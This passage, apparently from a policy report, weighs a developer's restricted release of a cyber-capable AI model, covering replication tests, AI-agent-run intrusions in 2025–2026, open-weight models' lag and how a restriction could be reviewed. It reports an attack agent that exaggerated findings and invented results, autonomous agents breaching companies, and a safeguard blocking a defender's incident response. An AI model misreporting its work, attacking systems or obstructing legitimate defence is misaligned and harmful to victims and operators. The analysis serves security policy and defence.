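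But Aisle gave these models a much easier job. It selected the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained the flaw, explained what the function did, and told the models which value came from the network. Mythos Preview first had to find the right place in the operating system. Even with this help, the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder for the models to recognise. One of the eight explained it fully, one came close, and another declared the code safe.

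After Aisle published the test, a reader found that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD code. Aisle then ran six models three times on each version. The models flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs, but also flagged the corrected code in 12 of 18. Only one model got every run right.

False alarms matter much more when a model has to search a whole program. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions contained a serious flaw, a model that flagged all ten and two-thirds of the 9,990 sound functions would produce 6,660 false alarms, or 666 for every real flaw. The actual false alarm rate would probably be lower, because corrected code closely resembles faulty code and Aisle's prompt may have encouraged the models to find something, but someone would still have to separate the real flaws from the false alarms. By comparison, at most a quarter of the reports in OpenAI's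 Linux run were false alarms.

Fort answers that a well-designed system can do the sorting, so the system matters more than the model. Aisle's record supports him better than the small-model test does. The company has reported more than 180 flaws that outsiders validated, including all 12 in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. In a discussion of the forum essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort distinguished this record from "toy experiments with tiny models". But Aisle used a range of models to find these flaws, including some of Anthropic's, so the record doesn't show what a small model could do.

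The essay lists Schneier and the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who quoted the Aisle test. Fort does not conclude from the test that a cheap model could replace Mythos Preview. He writes that it does not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second replication report and says that neither report rules out that Mythos is better at building exploits.

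Government testers have since found a large gap in that skill between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested whether models could build exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code they chose, on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 did so on none. A model with a true success rate above 8.6% would have less than a 2.5% chance of failing on all 41, so luck can't explain the gap.

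The sceptics were therefore largely right that the ability to recognise a flaw once someone has narrowed the search was no longer rare. But Anthropic has better evidence than they do on exploits, which are what an attacker needs.

### Warnings from governments and industry

People who had no AI model to sell also took the danger seriously. In April, Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, published *Former national cyber director* (2026), a commentary in Fortune whose headline said Mythos could "hack nearly anything". In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the alliance called for a response from the whole of society.

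On 27 August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports more than 100 signatories. The letter adds less independent evidence than that number suggests, because some signatories sell both the models and the defences. The Five Eyes agencies sell neither and can draw on secret intelligence about attackers, but a warning based on that intelligence is hard for outsiders to check until attacks begin.

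A sceptical reader of Schneier on Security commented on 17 April, ten days after the announcement, that there was no flood of fixes for critical flaws and therefore no evidence for Anthropic's claims. In September, Google found that disclosures of flaws and exploits had nearly doubled between January and August. The reader's observation may have been accurate in April, but it was too early to draw a lasting conclusion from it. The increase doesn't prove that Mythos was responsible, since other AI systems were finding flaws too.

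### The 2025 espionage campaign

AI-run attacks began before any developer restricted a model the way Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the Chinese-linked spying campaign that used its coding agent, and disclosed it that November. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the agent looked for ways in, exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved between machines, sorted the stolen data and wrote up its work. People stepped in at only a few decision points.

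Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the hands-on work. That figure measures effort, and the people running it still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets and built the system that directed the agent. They also had to check its claims, because it exaggerated its findings and invented some results. If an agent reports 20 stolen passwords and only five work, a person or another program has to find out which ones work.

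Outside analysts also stressed that the attackers used unsophisticated, mostly open-source tools. The novelty was how many targets a small team could handle at once. The campaigns Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing updates.

The campaign is weak evidence for restricting exploit building in particular, because the attackers did well enough without it. A developer that tested only for zero-day exploits could have judged this agent safe.

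### Attacks in 2026

A year later, attacks needed much less human help. On 25 September 2026, a hacker sent AI agents to break into more than 1,200 websites over several weeks and left them to work. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the agents breached about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code, or about $50 per breach, which makes even a firm as small as the wholesaler worth attacking.

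In November, Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop". According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's researchers found the agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The agent compared popular web applications before and after each update to work out what had been fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit. The server also held stolen data, and the operator seemed interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education sites.

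The FBI issued an alert on 13 November about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI models to automate intrusions. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the bureau as saying that attackers had used it since at least August and that it let people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. The Five Eyes warning was therefore roughly right about the timing, but it described specialised models, while the reported tools are mostly frameworks around general-purpose ones.

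AI's role in the largest recent British case is less certain. On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, announced disruption to some of its online services, and it later confirmed a cyberattack. Payments continued as normal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that his statement is not a completed forensic finding. The government has not named the tools.

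The published accounts don't link any of these attacks to Mythos Preview or another restricted model. Anthropic's supporters can argue that this shows the restriction worked, while its critics can argue that attackers didn't need such a model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the critics some support. It reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. But it also said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers nothing that ordinary criminals couldn't get.

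The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 also suggests that most attackers still get in by familiar routes. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, a misused account, a flaw in a public-facing application or an attack on a remote service. Restricting exploit building does little to prevent phishing or the misuse of accounts. It can help with the other two routes, though many of those attacks use flaws that already have a fix.

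However, Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. These exploits don't depend on victims being slow to update, so the rise may mean that attackers now find new flaws more easily. But this is a single month, and a sustained rise would be much stronger evidence. Defenders with better tools also notice more attacks, which could explain some of the increase.

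### A lead of four to seven months

Once attackers can download a model that has a given ability, restricting other models no longer keeps that ability from them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with older closed models. On short security exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

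If open models catch up in 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimates, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, counting from its announcement. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match that model's unusually large jump. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated, and open models stay on the old trend, they would take 11 to 14 months to catch up, which means between March and June 2027.

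Kimi K3 shows that the answer depends on the skill. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, five steps short of Mythos Preview's April version. It completed the attack in one in ten attempts, compared with three in ten for Mythos Preview, but that difference could be due to chance. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's parameters by 27 July, less than 16 weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

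The restriction on Mythos Preview probably protected some potential victims for much longer than others. Within four months, an open-weight model could do some of the same damage to a poorly defended firm like the wholesaler, once someone had given it initial access. Users of a well-defended browser were protected for longer, because Kimi K3 could not build the exploits.

Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly people make and install fixes. Suppose a partner finds a flaw in the remote-access program on the first day, the makers take two months to verify and repair it, and the wholesaler takes three months to install the update, as it did before. The wholesaler is then protected after five months. If attackers get a comparable model after seven months, it has two months to spare, but if they get one after four months, it is exposed for a month. If the partner doesn't find the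 flaw until the fourth month, the wholesaler is exposed in either case.

Even this example overstates the benefit of a head start. The system Google found used updates as clues, so attackers could learn what to look for from a fix published in the second month, and they wouldn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview to act on it. The wholesaler would then be in danger for the three months it took to install the update. This is why the NCSC, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, advises dealing with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. A head start helps a firm that follows this advice much more than one that doesn't.

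Restrictions can still be useful when the lag is short. If developers restrict each new generation for a few months, defenders will always have a better model than criminals can download. In the last section's worked example, unrestricted access would add $10 billion of harm in four months, so each month of delay would be worth up to $2.5 billion before subtracting the cost to defenders. Defenders lose their lead only if open models catch up completely or attackers gain access to the restricted ones.

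Open models are also cheaper for attackers. At the developers' list prices, a full-length attempt on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models on The Last Ones, and running it 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt doesn't help if it always gets stuck at the same step. But if a cheap model can finish an attack even occasionally, attackers can afford to keep trying.

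A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI describes Mythos as part of "a capability class that is likely to diffuse", and the evidence so far supports this. Because a restriction is unlikely to keep the capability scarce permanently, it should have an end date or a review date, and it should be judged by what defenders did in the meantime.

### Why a quiet year proves little

The absence of a disaster after a restriction does not show whether the restriction was justified. It is what we would expect if there was never any danger, as critics may say, and also if the restriction prevented a disaster, as the developer may say.

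The invented worm from the earlier chapter on severity shows how little a quiet year can prove. If the danger was real, a public release would have led to a 20% chance of a $10 billion worm within a year, and vetting reduced it to 5%. If the danger was exaggerated, suppose the chance was 1% whatever the developer did. A reviewer who starts out thinking that both explanations are equally likely, and then sees a year without such a worm, should calculate:

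0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 49%

The probability that the danger was real has fallen from 50% to 49%. Even if the developer had released the model to everyone, a year without an incident would only have reduced it to about 45% (0.80 ÷ 1.79). Measuring how often rare events happen takes many years, and models change every few months.

A worm during the restricted year would be more informative, raising the probability that the danger was real to about 83% (0.05 ÷ 0.06). It would also suggest that vetting had failed, unless the attackers had used a different model. Investigators would have to identify the model before anyone could judge the developer's decision.

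### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Reviewers can learn more from frequent, smaller events. The table lists what they should expect to see if the restriction worked, if the danger was exaggerated, or if the danger was real but the restriction achieved little.

| Evidence | Restriction worked | Danger was exaggerated | Restriction achieved little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixes during the head start | Many serious flaws that nobody else had found | Mostly minor or already known flaws | Many serious flaws found, few fixed in time |
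| Attacks after comparable models spread | They succeed mainly where people haven't installed the fixes | No noticeable rise | They succeed widely, including against partners' software |
| Models traced in attacks | Mostly weaker models that were already public | Comparable models appear but add little damage | The restricted model, used through stolen accounts, or an open-weight equal |
| Insured losses | Smaller rise where partners had checked the software | Little change anywhere | Similar rise everywhere |

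Evidence about fixes is the quickest to collect. For the flaws that Mythos Preview's partners reported, a reviewer would need to know how many were serious, how many users have installed the fixes and how many flaws other people found independently. In OpenAI's Linux run, other people seem to have found 38% of the flaws independently. If the rate is high, attackers might soon have found the flaws too, which makes early fixes more valuable, but keeping the model secret also did less to hide the flaws.

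Reviewers could compare the partners' software with similar software that nobody had checked. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers exploited 40 flaws in each group in the six months before the restriction. In the next six months, they exploit 30 in the partners' software and 50 in the rest. The apparent effect is

(30 − 40) − (50 − 40) = −20

By this estimate, attackers exploited 20 fewer flaws in the partners' software than they would have without the restriction. But they exploited 80 flaws in total in each period, so they may have moved from the partners' products to less protected ones, perhaps including the wholesaler's remote-access program. In that case, a reviewer who looked only at the difference would credit the restriction with preventing harm that it had moved elsewhere.

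Anthropic's staggered expansion allows a partial test of this. A reviewer could check whether attacks on the partners who joined in June fell only after they joined. If those attacks rose while the first group was getting its fixes, that would suggest attackers had shifted from the first group to the June group. However, the June group included suppliers of essential services, so the two groups differed from the start.

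Tracing attacks to a model is difficult, especially when attackers run the model on their own computers, because nobody keeps records of what they do with it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has records of what customers do, which is how Anthropic detected the 2025 spying campaign. Counting traced attacks will therefore make closed models look more dangerous, relative to open ones, than they are.

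Stolen access makes it harder to trace who misused a model. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into a firm's cloud account and ran AI models at its expense. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst. Criminals resell such access for between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens. The developer's records of a buyer's activity would lead to the firm whose account was stolen. The buyer also avoids any identity check, so reviewers should count how often restricted models are offered for resale.

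Unlike counts of attacks, insured losses measure damage in money. An insurer could compare claims per thousand customers before and after a model's release, separating customers who had installed the relevant fixes from those who hadn't. But claims can take a long time to settle, many small firms have no cyber insurance, and one large claim can account for most of a quarter's losses. Insurers may also demand better security after hearing warnings about the model, which would reduce losses whether or not the model was restricted.

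A fair review also counts the restriction's harm to defenders. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first asked a closed model for help, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Hugging Face could switch because it had the skills and equipment to run an open-weight model, but the wholesaler has neither. If safeguards often delay investigations like this one, the review should count the extra damage, however well they work against criminals.

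### Who should choose who is protected

Even if the evidence shows that a restriction reduced harm, people can still object to how it was decided. Schneier and Lie object that a private company chose which critical infrastructure to defend first. The company has limited staff and money, so it will miss things, and patients or electricity customers may be harmed by a choice they had no say in. This criticism would hold even if all of Anthropic's technical claims were true.

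The choice of who gets access affects which dangers people notice. Schneier and Lie fear that an attacker who knows medical devices or industrial controls could use a model to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers lack the knowledge to look for. They therefore want access for researchers in those fields as well as for the large software companies. But wider access creates more opportunities for leaks, as one reader objected in a comment on their essay, so each new group of researchers would need the same checks as other users.

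*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that restricted releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. It also warns that keeping models from bad actors will take money and attention away from repairing old, insecure systems. The attacks of late 2026 support the concern about repairs, since many used weaknesses that better maintenance would have removed. But a government can pay for repairs and limit access at the same time, and the limits may give it time to finish repairing.

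Giving the decision to governments still leaves some of the people it affects without a say. The US order that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 also affected defenders in allied countries. Voters can remove elected leaders for a bad decision, which is an advantage over a company's managers, but a hospital in Canada has no vote in US elections or on Anthropic's board.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access before they need them. They also suggest running models on domestic computers, sharing resources within a region and keeping open-weight models as a backup. Most countries could not train a leading model themselves, because the United States and China control about 90% of the necessary computing power. A guarantee would be most useful if it required notice before any withdrawal, so a security team could move its work to another tool.

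The British government responded to the November attack mainly by examining its own defences. Burnham ordered an expert-led review at the department and a rapid assessment across the rest of government, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. The government also plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Burnham wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency next year. He has called for safeguards, including independent oversight of developers and measures to prevent access by bad actors.

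Independent oversight would address Schneier and Lie's complaint only if the overseer could see the evidence and change the outcome. A developer may need to restrict a model within hours, before any outside body can meet, so it makes sense to let the developer decide first. An outside body could then review the decision after, say, 60 days. It would need the test records, the list of organisations with access, the reasons for refusing others and the number of serious flaws fixed. It should be able to extend or end the restriction, and to order the developer to give access to a neglected group, such as the makers of medical devices.
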